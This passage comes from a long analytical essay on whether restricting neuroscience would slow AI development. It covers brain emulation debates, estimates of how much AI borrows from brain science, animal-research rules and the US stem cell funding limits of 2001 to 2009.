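- Another group has already found the dangerous algorithms but has not yet built a dangerous AI with them, so that emulation research has little left to give away.
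- AI developers find partial emulations much harder to use than the critic expects.

The last of these seems the most doubtful part of the argument. A simulation could contain an algorithm without showing researchers how it works. AI researchers can read every number inside a language model, yet they still understand little of how it works. A simulated patch of cortex might be just as hard to understand, and much slower than the same algorithm written for a chip. The critic answers that developers can train a larger system around a component without understanding it. Developers already treat neural networks this way, but nobody knows whether a biological simulation would improve with size and training as those networks have.

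### Why some people want the research to go ahead

*Whole brain emulation*, a profile from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, sets out the more hopeful view, drawing mostly on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. An emulation might be easier to interpret than other AI, because we have long experience of understanding human minds. It might also inherit human motives. Researchers would almost certainly emulate a roundworm before a person, which would give society some warning.

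Each of these advantages has a weakness, and 80,000 Hours points out several. Human motives include cruelty and selfishness, and might not survive in a strange digital environment. The work could also yield *neuromorphic* AI, which borrows from the brain without reproducing one and which Bostrom considered less safe than other kinds. Other forms of AI might still overtake the emulations, and humanity would then face two dangerous transitions instead of one. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on work with Carl Shulman, Salamon accepted that a world with emulations would not be stable, but hoped they might help to build safe AI.

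In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might come to resemble the brain, made the narrower proposal of mapping brains without trying to emulate them. He divides the brain into two parts. One, mainly the cortex, runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm, and whoever works out that algorithm may be able to build powerful AI. The other, which he calls the Steering Subsystem, includes the hypothalamus and brainstem and holds the innate drives that make people seek food, feel lonely or care about each other. Studying those drives might teach developers a great deal about making AI kind, though AI does not need them to be capable.

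Byrnes thinks a complete wiring map would help much more with the drives than with the learning algorithm. Neuroscientists have published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex and have mapped a piece of it in great detail, and because the cortex is so uniform, a map of all of it would add little. A map also records the brain at a single moment, so it may show what an animal has learned but not how it learns. The Steering Subsystem, by contrast, consists of a few thousand distinct groups of neurons. He estimates that scientists carefully characterise about ten of these a year, so at that rate they would need centuries to finish. A map would show them which groups to study first.

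The critic is unconvinced, mainly because of the field's track record. AI safety researchers have often said that their work would speed up capabilities slightly and safety a lot, and the critic thinks the results have been bad and that funders could not tell the good projects from the harmful ones. Byrnes agrees that people should start out sceptical of such claims, but insists that somebody must then examine the particular argument. He thinks his preferred project has some chance of hastening AI, but that the chance is low enough to accept.

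They also disagree about what restriction can achieve. Byrnes doubts that anyone could shut down basic AI research everywhere, and notes that studying cheaper ways to enrich uranium is still legal all over the world. He adds that researchers seeking a successor to language models could present themselves as allies of people who want to pause language models. The critic thinks treaties, professional norms and social stigma together could delay AI considerably, since researchers who feel guilty or afraid are less likely to share their ideas. If a long delay is achievable, the critic's caution does little harm. If it isn't, research that helps with alignment is more valuable, and Byrnes has the better case. But his own project is slow. He imagines a rudimentary map of a human brain in about 2040, or in 2050 or later, and expects researchers to need more years to make sense of it.

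### Would emulation arrive in time?

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives a different reason not to invest in emulation: it would probably come too late to matter. The post forecasts AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. Even if AGI arrived first and took over the intellectual work, technicians would still have to grow neurons, test the methods on mice and slice a human brain. The post estimates that this would take about six months if everything went right the first time, and realistically more than a year.

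The emulations would also be expensive. Each would need 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent, cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, and run at no more than about five times human speed. An hour of an emulated expert's work would cost 40 to 200 times as much as an hour of work from a living expert paid $200 an hour. Other AI systems would be cheaper than either, so on this view emulations could matter only where people needed a human mind.

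To estimate the value of investing now, the post imagines that governments have halted AI development worldwide while scientists build emulations, which takes 12 months. Spending $100 million beforehand would bring the emulations forward by about 0.3 months. This helps only if the halt would otherwise have collapsed during that short interval. If the halt has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, the probability is roughly

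0.3 × h × e^(−12h)

which is greatest when h is 1/12, and is then 0.9%. The post uses 0.3%, because the timing is unlikely to be ideal. It then assumes a 10% chance that emulations would be useful in principle, a 10% chance that such a halt is politically possible, and a reduction of 10 percentage points in existential risk if the emulations arrive in time. Multiplying 0.003 by 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 gives three in a million. The post states this as 0.3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of risk removed per billion dollars, and concludes that an investment of this kind is probably not cost-effective.

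These are guesses, as the post makes clear. Raising each of the two 10% chances to 50% would multiply the benefit by 25. The estimate leaves out what researchers might learn about alignment along the way, which is most of what Byrnes hopes for. It also omits the harm the critic fears, which the post estimates separately and finds very small. The harm estimate depends on how much AI developers use brain science.

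### How much AI takes from brain science

Artificial neural networks take their name and basic idea from the brain, but AI researchers now mostly cite each other. *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) traced references in AI papers from 1950 onwards. Early AI researchers cited subjects such as philosophy comparatively often. Later ones cite mathematics and computer science most strongly, and cite psychology relatively less than before.

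Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023) found a similar change in natural language processing, the branch of AI that produced today's language models. In *We are Who We Cite*, they analysed about 77,000 papers and measured the diversity of the fields cited as the chance that two citations picked at random belong to different fields. This fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022. If one field received most of the citations and the rest were spread thinly across many others, its share would have grown from about 65% to 83%. Less than 3% of the citations went to psychology.

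Neither study counts neuroscience as a separate field, so both are indirect evidence about it. Citations can also miss influence. People stop citing an idea once it is in every textbook, and few who use artificial neurons cite the biologists who described real ones. One paper may introduce an idea from biology to AI, and thousands of later papers may cite only that one. Some ideas spread through people who change fields, such as Demis Hassabis, who earned a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience before co-founding DeepMind. AI companies also leave much of their work unpublished. Because the AI literature has grown so quickly, a field's share of the citations can fall even if AI researchers borrow as many useful ideas from it as before.

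Citations can exaggerate influence too. A favourite example of the link between the fields is temporal-difference learning, a method by which a program learns from the errors in its own predictions. Richard Sutton drew on animal psychology and mathematics when he published the method, nearly a decade before brain scientists found in the 1990s that dopamine neurons behave much like it. Their finding confirmed the method. Samuel Gershman (2024) argues that in most of the standard examples the ideas went mainly from AI to neuroscience.

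An appendix to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates neuroscience's contribution to deep learning by classifying the field's main innovations by whether neuroscience was a real cause of them. On a generous reading, neuroscience accounts for 20% of the breakthroughs over the field's whole history and about 5% over the past 15 years, with almost none in the last five. Spending suggests an even smaller figure, since the appendix puts AI research at $100–200 billion a year and the relevant parts of neuroscience at $2–4 billion, about 2% as much. Its final estimate is an average contribution of 3%, with zero as the most likely single value.

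This is close to the dependence share of 0.02 used earlier for brain research. With a share of 0.03 in the earlier five-year example, cutting the world's relevant neuroscience by 30% would delay AI by about ten days, and ending it altogether would delay AI by about five weeks. The appendix instead estimates how much spending would speed AI up. It finds that $100 million would buy about 7% of a year's relevant neuroscience, which would bring AI forward by about 18 hours (7% of 3% of a year). If so, preventing that spending would delay AI by about the same amount.

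The appendix is a rough analysis that the post's author wrote mostly with Claude, Anthropic's language model, and describes as less polished than the main text. It gives the relevant neuroscience budget as $2–4 billion in one place and $1–2 billion in another, and the larger figure would roughly halve those 18 hours. Budgets are also a poor measure of the value of ideas, since a cheap discovery may be worth a great deal and a company may not pay for research that its rivals could also use.

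The research may not contribute a steady 3% of progress, because current methods might reach a limit that only an idea from the brain could overcome. The appendix allows for a 20% chance in each decade of a discovery that brings AI forward by five years, which averages out at 10% of progress. If the same model uses 10%, ending the research would delay AI by about four months. But that is an average, and AI developers would lose nothing in four decades out of five and might lose years in the other.

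The critic can accept the citation record and still expect such a discovery. On the critic's account, AI has taken little from the brain because neuroscientists have not yet learned much worth taking. Past citations are not enough to tell whether this will change. The critic also expects ordinary neuroscience to produce few dangerous results soon, and so objects mainly to work aimed at emulation. Fewer than 500 people work specifically on brain emulation, and its funding is probably in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. If this work contributed to AI progress in proportion to its funding, ending it would delay AI by less than a day.

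### The money behind Flourish

Some investors are betting that AI developers can still learn something important from the brain. In June 2026 the start-up Flourish raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion. Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish* (2026) lists Bezos, Lux Capital, Catalio Capital and Alphabet's venture arm among the backers. Thomas Reardon, who used to run Meta's work on neural interfaces, founded the company with Rob Williams, a former Amazon vice-president.

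Their aim is close to what the critic fears. Neuroscientists and AI researchers at Flourish work together on biological experiments to find what *Flourish, une startup soutenue par Jeff Bezos, lève 500 millions de dollars*, an article on a French technology site, calls the fundamental algorithm of thought. One of its neuroscientists has described collecting data at several scales to find the brain's "core algorithm". The founders want a system that keeps learning as people do and runs on 50 watts or less. According to bb.lv's *Владелец 219-миллиардного состояния Безос создает искусственный мозг* (2026), a Latvian news report based on a *Wired* article, the company admits it has no results to show yet, though it hopes to present several models soon. Bezos has now invested $100 million, the first half of it after a short presentation over Zoom.

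The $500 million funding round is large for this field, equal to three to six months of the world's spending on relevant neuroscience, using the lower of the two budget figures above. It shows what investors hope to get from studying the brain, but is little evidence that they will get it. A second group, Astera Neuro, has a similar plan and similar funding. If more money follows, the dependence share could rise, and estimates based on the past 15 years would be too low.

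Private money also changes which restrictions would work. A public funder that refused to pay for brain-inspired AI would have no influence over Flourish, and some of the neuroscientists who lost funding might go to work there. Publication norms would not help much either, since a company can use its own discoveries without publishing them. The remaining option is the law, which can regulate how a company treats laboratory animals or obtains human tissue but would be harder to apply to a few researchers turning a published map into an algorithm.

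### Ethical limits on emulation

Emulation research raises ethical questions that are unrelated to when AI arrives. Nobody knows whether a simulated mouse would feel anything, so in *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Sandberg proposed that researchers assume an emulated animal could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. They would then not run an experiment on an emulated mouse if it would be too cruel for a living one. Researchers could in principle give an emulation perfect pain relief by blocking the output of its pain systems, but Sandberg warned that this would fail if there were undiscovered sources of suffering.

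A regulator could turn this principle into a rule that requires laboratories to get approval before running an emulated vertebrate and limits how long they run it and what they do to it. Such a rule would slow validation, since a team must run an emulated mouse many times, with errors, before trying to emulate a person. Small errors in modeling how neurons change could affect an emulation much as long-term drug use affects a person, so early versions might well be in distress.

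Human emulation also depends on consent. Current scanning methods destroy the brain, so a living volunteer would have to agree to die, and most legal systems would not let a laboratory accept the offer. Using donors who have already died avoids this problem, but someone who leaves a brain to science has not agreed to have a copy of it run. Even a donor who agreed explicitly could not know what the copy would go through. A strict ethics committee might therefore refuse every human emulation until animal work had shown that the copies were sound.

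Such limits already shape the field. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* concludes that cell-by-cell recordings of activity throughout a human brain will probably remain "permanently out of reach due to physical and ethical constraints". Researchers must therefore extrapolate from animals or indirect measurements, or use machine learning to fill in what they cannot measure. If the critic is right, this substitution makes matters worse, because the replacement methods add capability without making the emulation more human.

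The rules on consent and suffering are also poorly suited to delaying AI, because they apply most strictly to complete human emulations, the one product of this research that the critic would welcome. Running a model of one neuron requires no donor's permission, and the model probably cannot suffer. The same may be true of a patch of cortex, though Sandberg's principle gives little guidance about it because no animal consists only of such a patch. Restricting the earlier stages would require limits on collecting the data, much of which comes from experiments on living animals.

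## Limits on animal experiments in neuroscience

To learn what individual neurons do, neuroscientists usually have to put electrodes or other instruments into a living brain, and they can rarely do this to people. They mostly use mice and rats, and a much smaller number of monkeys to study the parts of the brain involved in planning and reasoning. Many countries restrict these experiments by law, and some neuroscientists say the restrictions threaten progress in AI as well as in medicine.

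### How the rules work

The main European law is Directive 2010/63, whose long-term goal is to end animal research as alternatives become available. Until then, scientists must follow the 3Rs: replace animals with other methods where possible, reduce their number, and refine procedures so that the animals suffer less. *The continued need for animals to advance brain research* (Homberg, Adan and colleagues, 2021) explains that many European countries require a laboratory to obtain a project licence lasting up to five years, and then a local body's approval for the actual experiment. Changing the plan requires an amendment, even to use fewer animals.

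The directive gives monkeys extra protection. The National Academies' *Animals in Neuroscience Research* (2012), a chapter from the summary of an American workshop, quotes it as allowing primate research only in "biomedical areas essential for the benefit of human beings" where no alternative exists. The directive also permits basic research on primates. A laboratory could hardly win approval for an experiment by saying it would improve AI, but it might win approval for the same experiment by citing its relevance to dementia. The rule therefore does little to prevent research that AI developers could use.

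American law is looser in one important respect. The Animal Welfare Act does not cover mice and rats, the mammals that neuroscientists use most.

A few species have almost complete protection. In 2011 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine concluded that nearly all invasive research on chimpanzees was unjustified. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, announced an end to such research in 2013 and promised in 2015 to retire all its chimpanzees. The last of them will start leaving a Texas laboratory in early 2027, according to FOX 7 Austin's *NIH-owned chimpanzees at Texas facility to be relocated to Louisiana federal sanctuary* (2026). Some researchers had warned that stopping would stall clinical progress, according to a *Letter to the Editor* (2025) in a medical ethics journal. But by 2015, VICE's *America's Last NIH Research Chimps Are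 Retiring* reports, an NIH review had found almost no remaining need for the animals. Because scientists gave up chimpanzees when they had little need for them, this ban is weak evidence of how losing monkeys or mice would affect research.

### Delays and substitution

Homberg and colleagues complain mostly about delay. The first approval should take about six months, but they report that German authorities process 80% of applications late. They also report that paperwork and approvals often take longer than the proposed experiment. If scientists have to wait for permission to pursue an unexpected finding, their animals may grow too old, and they must then repeat the whole experiment with new ones.

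They think the rules suit drug testing better than basic research, because drug testers know in advance what they are looking for. Their example is the discovery of grid cells, neurons that fire at regular distances as an animal moves. May-Britt and Edvard Moser, who won a Nobel Prize for the discovery in 2014, found the cells by recording from a brain area that feeds into the hippocampus. They had no clear idea of what they would see, so nobody could have put the experiment into a detailed five-year plan.

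These scientists want looser rules for their own work, and some of their co-authors work for organisations that defend animal research. The German figure is the only measurement they give. They name no study that the rules stopped altogether and do not estimate how many discoveries the rules delayed.

Animal counts show more clearly how laboratories respond to restrictions. Until the mid-1980s, neurophysiologists often used cats, which were cheap, withstood long operations and could carry bulky instruments. New American regulations then made cats much more expensive to use, and public opinion turned against experiments on pets. At the American workshop, held in July 2011, the neuroscientist Bill Yates showed that the use of most species covered by official US counts had fallen between 1979 and 2009, while the use of primates had risen slightly. NIH funding had grown enormously over the same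 period, so he inferred that much of the work had moved to rodents, which the counts leave out. Smaller instruments and genetically modified mice also encouraged the change, and the counts cannot separate the effects of these advances from those of the rules. If the rules did drive researchers away from cats, the researchers mainly switched to other animals.

Animal welfare standards can also limit research by making it more expensive. Roger Lemon, of University College London, told the workshop that a laboratory macaque cost about £20,000 in Britain, plus £50 to £70 a day for housing and care, partly because of rising welfare standards. At those rates, one monkey would cost between £110,000 and £150,000 over five years. Lemon thought the expense ensured that nobody did trivial work on primates, but he also feared that it threatened serious research.

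### The American changes of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the NIH said it would rely less on animals and more on alternatives such as organoids, which are small cultures of human tissue that imitate part of an organ. Willamette Week's *National Institutes of Health Cuts Back on Animal Experiments* (2025) reported that the drug regulator, the FDA, had announced two weeks earlier that it would also cut back on animal testing. In November 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) said it would close a primate laboratory used mainly for HIV research, and in January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set a goal of ending tests on mammals by 2035. Drug tests, HIV research and chemical tests have little to do with how brains compute, so the changes at the FDA, CDC and EPA would hardly affect AI even if the agencies carried them out in full.

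The people behind the changes have different motives. The Economist's *A bipartisan coalition is taking aim at animal research* describes an alliance of progressive Democrats, who object to cruelty, and conservatives, who object to waste. Anthony Bellotti, who founded the conservative campaign group White Coat Waste, told the magazine, "I don't care about the science."

The largest of the seven national primate centres, in Oregon, came under the most pressure. The university that runs it voted in February 2026 to negotiate with the NIH about turning it into a sanctuary. By July the university's president had concluded that no federal money was available for the conversion, and the board voted instead for a plan to shrink the colony of about 4,500 animals "substantially", stop selling monkeys to other institutions, and keep only research that nobody else could do. Already funded projects may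 finish. The plan has no deadline or target size, and The Transmitter's *Oregon primate research center to downsize monkey colony, pivot to non-animal models* quotes the president telling staff that "not much is going to change in the next couple years".

Federal funding had probably continued too, since an Oregon research official and animal-rights campaigners, who deplore it, both say so. In January the official told the board that the centre was receiving "award after award after award", according to Willamette Week's *Despite Trump Administration Threats, Federal Funds Keep Flowing to Primate Center* (2026). In November Rise for Animals' *No More Monkey Labs* (2026) accused the NIH of saying one thing about animal research and funding another.

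American neuroscience has lost far more money for reasons unrelated to animals. The budget of the BRAIN Initiative, a federal programme for brain maps and new recording tools, fell from $680 million to $402 million in 2024. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review reports a further cut of $81 million in 2025, to $321 million. Payments from the NIH as a whole have also slowed. Congress rejected a proposal to cut the agency's 2026 budget by 41%, but WXXI News' *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved. Here's what the numbers show* (2026) found that by early July the NIH was committing its money 42 days later than in 2021–2024, partly because of an extra layer of political review.

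### Monkeys and deep learning

Three American neuroscientists, Cory Miller, Anthony Movshon and Doris Tsao, make the strongest claim about how much AI owes to this research. In *Without monkeys, neuroscience has no future*, published in The Transmitter, they write that research on the circuits for monkey vision directly inspired deep learning, the method behind today's AI. They expect such research to inspire further advances in AI, because a brain uses far less energy than a data centre. They add that monkey research receives less than 1% of the NIH budget, or a few hundred million dollars a year.

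Neuroscientists who credit their field with inspiring deep learning are defending its grants, and an idea that helped at the start may not be helping AI developers now. They also argue that early research needs public funding because companies won't pay for work that takes so long to apply. If so, a limit imposed today might not affect AI for many years, which counts against restriction as a way to delay it.

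The table below gives rough estimates of the delay from the earlier model of slower progress, again with advanced AI five years away and a two-year lag. It uses the neuroscience estimates already given, 3% of AI progress and $2–4 billion a year of relevant spending. It probably overstates the delays because it also assumes that all the lost money would have gone to relevant work and that nobody replaces it.

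| Restriction or cut | Loss to neuroscience | Delay to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon centre closes | $56 million a year from the NIH | less than a day |
| NIH stops funding monkey brain research | about $300 million a year | 2.5–5 days |
| BRAIN Initiative cuts of 2024 and 2025 | $359 million a year | 3–6 days |
| Every neuroscience project in the world waits six extra months for approval | half a year's results, once | 5–6 days |

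If neuroscience supplied 10% of AI progress, to allow for a rare breakthrough, the longest of these delays would still be about three weeks.

The wait for approval has a limited effect because it delays results without reducing how many are produced each year afterwards. If the paperwork caused laboratories to complete fewer projects, that loss would last as long as the rules did.

Requiring neuroscientists to replace animals might even help AI developers. The American government wants to support computer models of the brain, among other alternatives, and an AI company can use a working model more easily than a table of recordings from a monkey. Homberg and colleagues point out that a model can contain only what scientists already know, so modellers would eventually suffer from the lack of new data. But moving neuroscientists from animal work to modelling could speed up the transfer of ideas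 to AI in the few years that matter to someone trying to delay it.

### From Tübingen to Shanghai

Homberg and colleagues warn that researchers will emigrate if their working conditions become unbearable. The best-known case is Nikos Logothetis, who studied monkeys' brains at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen, Germany.

In September 2014 animal-rights activists began a campaign against Logothetis's laboratory, using film of its monkeys. One monkey in the film vomits, apparently because electrodes had damaged blood vessels in its brain. About 800 people demonstrated outside the laboratory, and Logothetis and his family received death threats, according to The Economist's *Attitudes towards experimenting on monkeys are diverging*. His employer, the Max Planck Society (2015), said that the activists had edited the images selectively and shown some out of context.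 On 1 May 2015 the society announced that he would finish his approved primate studies and then work only on rodents.

Logothetis later faced charges of breaking animal-welfare law, which were dismissed. By July 2018 the Max Planck Society had suspended part of his management role, and neuroscientists protested that it had failed to support him. The society replied in an open letter that it remained committed to primate research and that he alone had decided to stop his. Speaking of Research's *World renowned neuroscientist and animal researcher, Nikos Logothetis, moves to China* (2020) reported that he announced in January 2020 that he was taking his research to China with several colleagues. He planned to work in a new facility in Shanghai.

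No German law had forbidden his research, although the case is often described as regulation driving science abroad. He gave it up under public pressure and at first used rodents instead of monkeys. Nearly five years passed before he announced the move. The case shows that a determined scientist with an international reputation can move his work to another country, but it doesn't show how many others do, because scientists who quietly change subject seldom make the news. Economists have measured relocation properly only in other fields, such as stem cell research.

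China can host more of this work. Miller, Movshon and Tsao count 23 government-backed monkey facilities there, against seven national centres in the United States. El Espectador's *Los monos que podrían desatar una guerra comercial*, using customs data gathered by the journal *Science*, reports that China imported about 2,400 monkeys in 2023 and more than 13,000 in 2025. Most of this growth seems to come from China's expanding biomedical industry, so it is weak evidence about brain research.

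The same data show how well buyers can replace a lost supply. China was a leading source of monkeys for American laboratories until it stopped exporting live animals early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Cambodia then supplied more than 18,000 a year, until an American smuggling prosecution in 2022 nearly ended that trade. Mauritius, Vietnam and other countries now send about 19,000 a year, still well short of the roughly 60,000 that American researchers use.

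### The cost to patients

Some patients have benefited greatly from these experiments. Surgeons treat Parkinson's disease by stimulating areas deep in the brain, a technique researchers developed mainly in primates. Cochlear implants for deaf people also came partly from animal work. Scientists in Oregon have found macaques with a natural mutation that causes a condition like Batten disease, a fatal disorder of the nervous system. The National Primate Research Centers (2026) say that no other known primate develops the condition naturally.

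Critics answer that results in animals often don't hold in people. The 2025 letter notes that scientists have tested hundreds of HIV vaccines in primates, and regulators have approved none for people. This is a fair reason to be cautious about forecasts of cures, but HIV has been an unusually difficult target, and the vaccine failures are weak evidence about research on movement or vision.

According to Lemon, about 100,000 people in Britain have a stroke each year, and roughly half are left with a serious hand disability. If a restriction delayed an effective therapy by one year, and the therapy had to begin soon after the stroke, about 50,000 people in Britain alone would miss it.

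In the model, stopping all NIH-funded monkey brain research for a year would delay AI by less than two days. Someone very worried about AI could argue that even this short delay justifies losing the research, although it sounds like a terrible trade. McAleese guesses that each year of alignment research lowers the risk by one percentage point. At that rate, a delay of a day and a half would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by about 0.004 percentage points, which would save more than 300,000 lives on average in a world of eight billion people.

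The sign of this estimate is as doubtful as its size. The calculation assumes that safety research continues at full speed, but Byrnes's project, for one, relies on brain research that scientists do largely in animals, so the restriction might lead to more deaths from AI as well as from stroke. A direct limit on AI development could also delay AI by a day or two without harming stroke patients. The risk from AI is therefore a poor reason to restrict animal research.

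### The case for the animals

The argument for protecting the animals does not depend on concerns about AI. A monkey cannot consent to an experiment, gains nothing from it, and may live for years with an implant in its skull. Scientists value monkeys because their brains closely resemble ours, but that resemblance also makes it more likely that they suffer as we would. However much they might learn, researchers do not perform such experiments on human infants, who cannot consent either. Someone who defends the experiments on monkeys must explain why the difference in species justifies them. *The Three Pillars of Ethical Research with Nonhuman Primates* (Johnson, Fenton and Jensvold, 2024), developed with an anti-vivisection society, sets out a path away from harmful research on primates under the headings of harmonisation, replacement and justice.

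Homberg and colleagues reply that most people eat meat and so already accept using animals for human benefit. They conclude that experiments should also be acceptable if the animals are similarly well cared for and humanely killed. Many opponents of animal research are therefore inconsistent, but they could become consistent by giving up meat. The better defence is that medical research may relieve serious suffering that scientists cannot yet relieve in any other way. This defence is strongest for research closest to a treatment.

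That defence depends on how good the alternatives are. Cory Booker, a Democratic senator, told The Economist that the alternatives already make most animal testing unnecessary. Sergiu Pasca, a Stanford neuroscientist who builds organoids, said that replacing animals was "just simply not on the table". An organoid has no body and cannot behave, so it is of little use for studying how an animal decides or remembers.

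Most supporters of replacing animal experiments hope that Pasca is wrong and that scientists will one day learn as much about the brain without harming animals. If scientists succeed, AI developers will have as much neuroscience to draw on as before.

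## US limits on stem cell funding, 2001 to 2009

Nobody has measured how much neuroscience the rules on animal experiments prevent, but economists have measured how another American restriction affected research: the refusal to fund most work on human embryonic stem cells. These cells have little to do with AI, but the case shows how scientists respond when a large public funder withholds money on ethical grounds.

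### The August 2001 policy

Embryonic stem cells come from embryos a few days old and can turn into any of the body's more than 200 cell types. James Thomson, of the University of Wisconsin, first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998. His method destroyed the embryo, which people who believe an embryo has the moral standing of a person consider a kind of killing. The isolated cells keep dividing, forming *lines* that laboratories can share, so one embryo can supply many experiments.

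The Dickey-Wicker amendment already barred federal money for destroying embryos, and Thomson had relied on money from Geron, a biotechnology company. In August 2000, under President Clinton, the NIH agreed to fund research on stem cell lines that others had derived, and it invited applications. The Bush administration put the applications on hold. On 9 August 2001 Bush announced a compromise that allowed federal money for research on existing lines but not for deriving or studying new ones. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2001) put the number of existing lines at more than 60 and quoted Bush's reasoning that for these lines "the life and death decision has already been made", whereas paying for work on new ones would encourage people to destroy more embryos. States, companies and charities could still fund research that the federal government would not.

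In one sense, Bush's policy loosened the limits. The NIH had made no awards under Clinton's guidelines, so Bush was the first president to fund embryonic stem cell research, and by 2005 the federal government was spending about $24 million a year on it. But scientists had expected more, and the approved cell lines disappointed them. Laboratories had grown the lines on mouse cells, which contaminated most of the lines and made them unsuitable for treating patients.

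Scientists who used private money to study newer stem cell lines had to keep that work physically and administratively separate from government-funded research. The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* describes the effect on Fred Gage of the Salk Institute, who was studying how an embryonic stem cell becomes a brain cell. Privately funded work required raising the money and setting up a second laboratory with its own staff and equipment. Gage said he was "limiting my effort in this field".

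### Measuring the shortfall

The fullest measurement of the policy's effect is in *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012). They started with 16 papers on human embryonic stem cells that were treated as seminal in a June 2001 NIH report, and counted the later papers that cited them, up to 2007. The American share of this follow-on work might have fallen for reasons unrelated to Bush's policy, such as the growth of science in Asia, so they needed to compare it with a second field that was subject to the same general trends but not the policy.

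The researchers chose RNA interference, a way of switching off particular genes, as the comparison. Like stem cell research, it was a breakthrough in cell biology that Americans had pioneered in 1998, and it had spread abroad at a similar rate before 2001. Stem cell laboratories could not easily switch to it. The researchers' method, called **difference-in-differences**, measures how the gap between American and foreign follow-on work on stem cells changed after the policy, then subtracts the change in the same gap for RNA interference. The result is the estimated effect of the policy.

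As a check, they repeated the calculation with two other comparison groups: articles printed next to the stem cell papers in the same journals, and important papers on adult or animal stem cells. The table gives the change in American follow-on research relative to foreign research, measured against each group.

| Period | Against RNA interference | Against neighbouring articles | Against other stem cell research |
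|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | −51% | −37% | −28% (not significant) |
| 2002–2003 | −59% | −46% | −36% |
| 2004–2007 | −29% | −23% | +5% (not significant) |

In their summary, Furman and colleagues put the overall shortfall at 35–40%. It was worst in 2003, when American output was only 40% of the expected level. Output then recovered to between 66% and 74% of that level in 2004–2006 and to 79% in 2007. The 2007 figure is, as they say, statistically indistinguishable from a full recovery, but its margin of error runs from about half the expected level to a fifth above it.

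The fall in 2001 is hard to attribute to the policy itself, because Bush announced it in August and the researchers estimate that a project takes six months to a year to reach publication. They attribute the early fall to uncertainty after the 2000 presidential election, and they accept that uncertainty may have done some of the later damage too. But a fall of half seems large for a year in which many of the papers must have come from projects begun before the election. The estimate for 1999 was also low, by 36%, although that result was only marginally significant and most of the gap had closed by 2000. The low point in 2002 and 2003 is better evidence, because it shows up against all three comparison groups.

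A delay to AI would depend on the loss to research worldwide, which the study measures much less precisely. It found no significant change in worldwide stem cell output relative to RNA interference, but the margin of error runs from a fall of more than 40% to a doubling. The American share of papers gives a rough alternative estimate. Up to 2001, the United States produced about half of the follow-on papers from the nine leading countries. If it would otherwise have kept that share, the policy cut world output by about 30% in 2002–2003 and 15% in 2004–2007, or by less if foreign laboratories took over some of the work.

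### How the work continued

Rich universities recovered first. Output at the 25 leading American research universities fell by about 33% on average, then returned almost to the expected level after 2003. Elsewhere, it fell by 46% and had recovered only partly by 2007. Furman and colleagues also interviewed scientists and concluded that the policy mattered most where researchers had little funding besides federal money.

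A rich university could replace federal money with donations, as Harvard did. It founded a stem cell institute in 2004, which had attracted about $50 million from donors by 2006, about twice what the federal government had spent on human embryonic stem cell research nationwide in 2005. The institute then needed time to hire people and build separate laboratories, which may explain why the recovery took a few years. Across the country, private funding seems to have roughly matched public funding.

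State governments offered larger sums, but the money came too late to start the recovery in American output, which began in 2004. In November of that year Californians passed Proposition 71, which authorised $3 billion in bonds for stem cell research, but lawsuits held up the bonds until 2007. In December 2005 New Jersey became the first state to pay for research projects, and even in 2007 scientists had received only a small part of what the states had promised. Some states restricted the research instead, and Louisiana banned the destruction of embryos for any purpose. Most states with strong biology departments were permissive, however, so state bans mostly applied where there was little research to stop.

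The Scientist's *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune* argues that the federal policy increased total funding for stem cells by provoking states, companies and donors to act. That may be true, but research output still fell well short for several years because the pledged money had to be spent before it could produce papers.

American scientists could also get around the policy by working with foreign partners. Britain, Israel, Sweden, Singapore and several other countries allowed scientists to derive new lines, so an American could leave that work to a colleague there. Foreign governments had less money to offer than the American government, though, and at first few laboratories abroad had the skills. Papers written only by Americans were affected most, while the number with both American and foreign authors fell in 2001 and then kept pace. Because Americans could collaborate without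 moving, a count of scientists who emigrated would miss most of the research that moved abroad.

### Reprogrammed cells

Scientists also found a substitute for the embryos. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka and Kazutoshi Takahashi, of Kyoto University, added four genes to mouse skin cells and obtained cells that behaved much like embryonic stem cells. In 2007 Yamanaka's group and Thomson's each did the same with human cells. Scientists can make these **induced pluripotent stem cells** from a consenting adult's cells without destroying an embryo.

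The restriction may have contributed to this discovery. It made any alternative to embryos more valuable to American scientists, and the government paid generously for research on other stem cells. In a radio address two days after his announcement, Bush (2001), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, promised $250 million that year for work on umbilical cord, placenta, adult and animal cells, about ten times what embryonic research received in 2005. Thomson, who made the human version at the same time as Yamanaka, worked in the United States.

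The evidence that the restriction caused the discovery is weak, though. The first success came in Japan, in mouse cells, which Bush's policy did not cover. Yamanaka has said that he wanted to avoid using human embryos, but that wish came from the ethical objection, which scientists would have known about whatever the US government funded. The shortfall measured against work on other stem cells is the smallest in the table. It would be the largest if many Americans had switched to those cells from embryonic ones, because American work on them would have grown.

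The substitute for embryonic stem cells also depended on research with them. Yamanaka looked for his four genes among those that matter in these cells, and biologists needed embryonic cells to judge how closely the substitute matched them. The International Society for Stem Cell Research still calls embryonic cells the "gold standard". A complete ban in 1998 might therefore have delayed the human version of the substitute too. Bush's policy may have avoided this because it was mild, leaving scientists some lines to work with and a strong reason to want something better.

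Scientists who already relied on embryonic stem cells kept using them for many years, even after reprogrammed cells offered an ethically easier and often cheaper alternative. According to NIH (2026), its funding for embryonic stem cell research has been roughly flat since 2019, while its funding for research on reprogrammed cells has kept rising.

### How long the limits lasted

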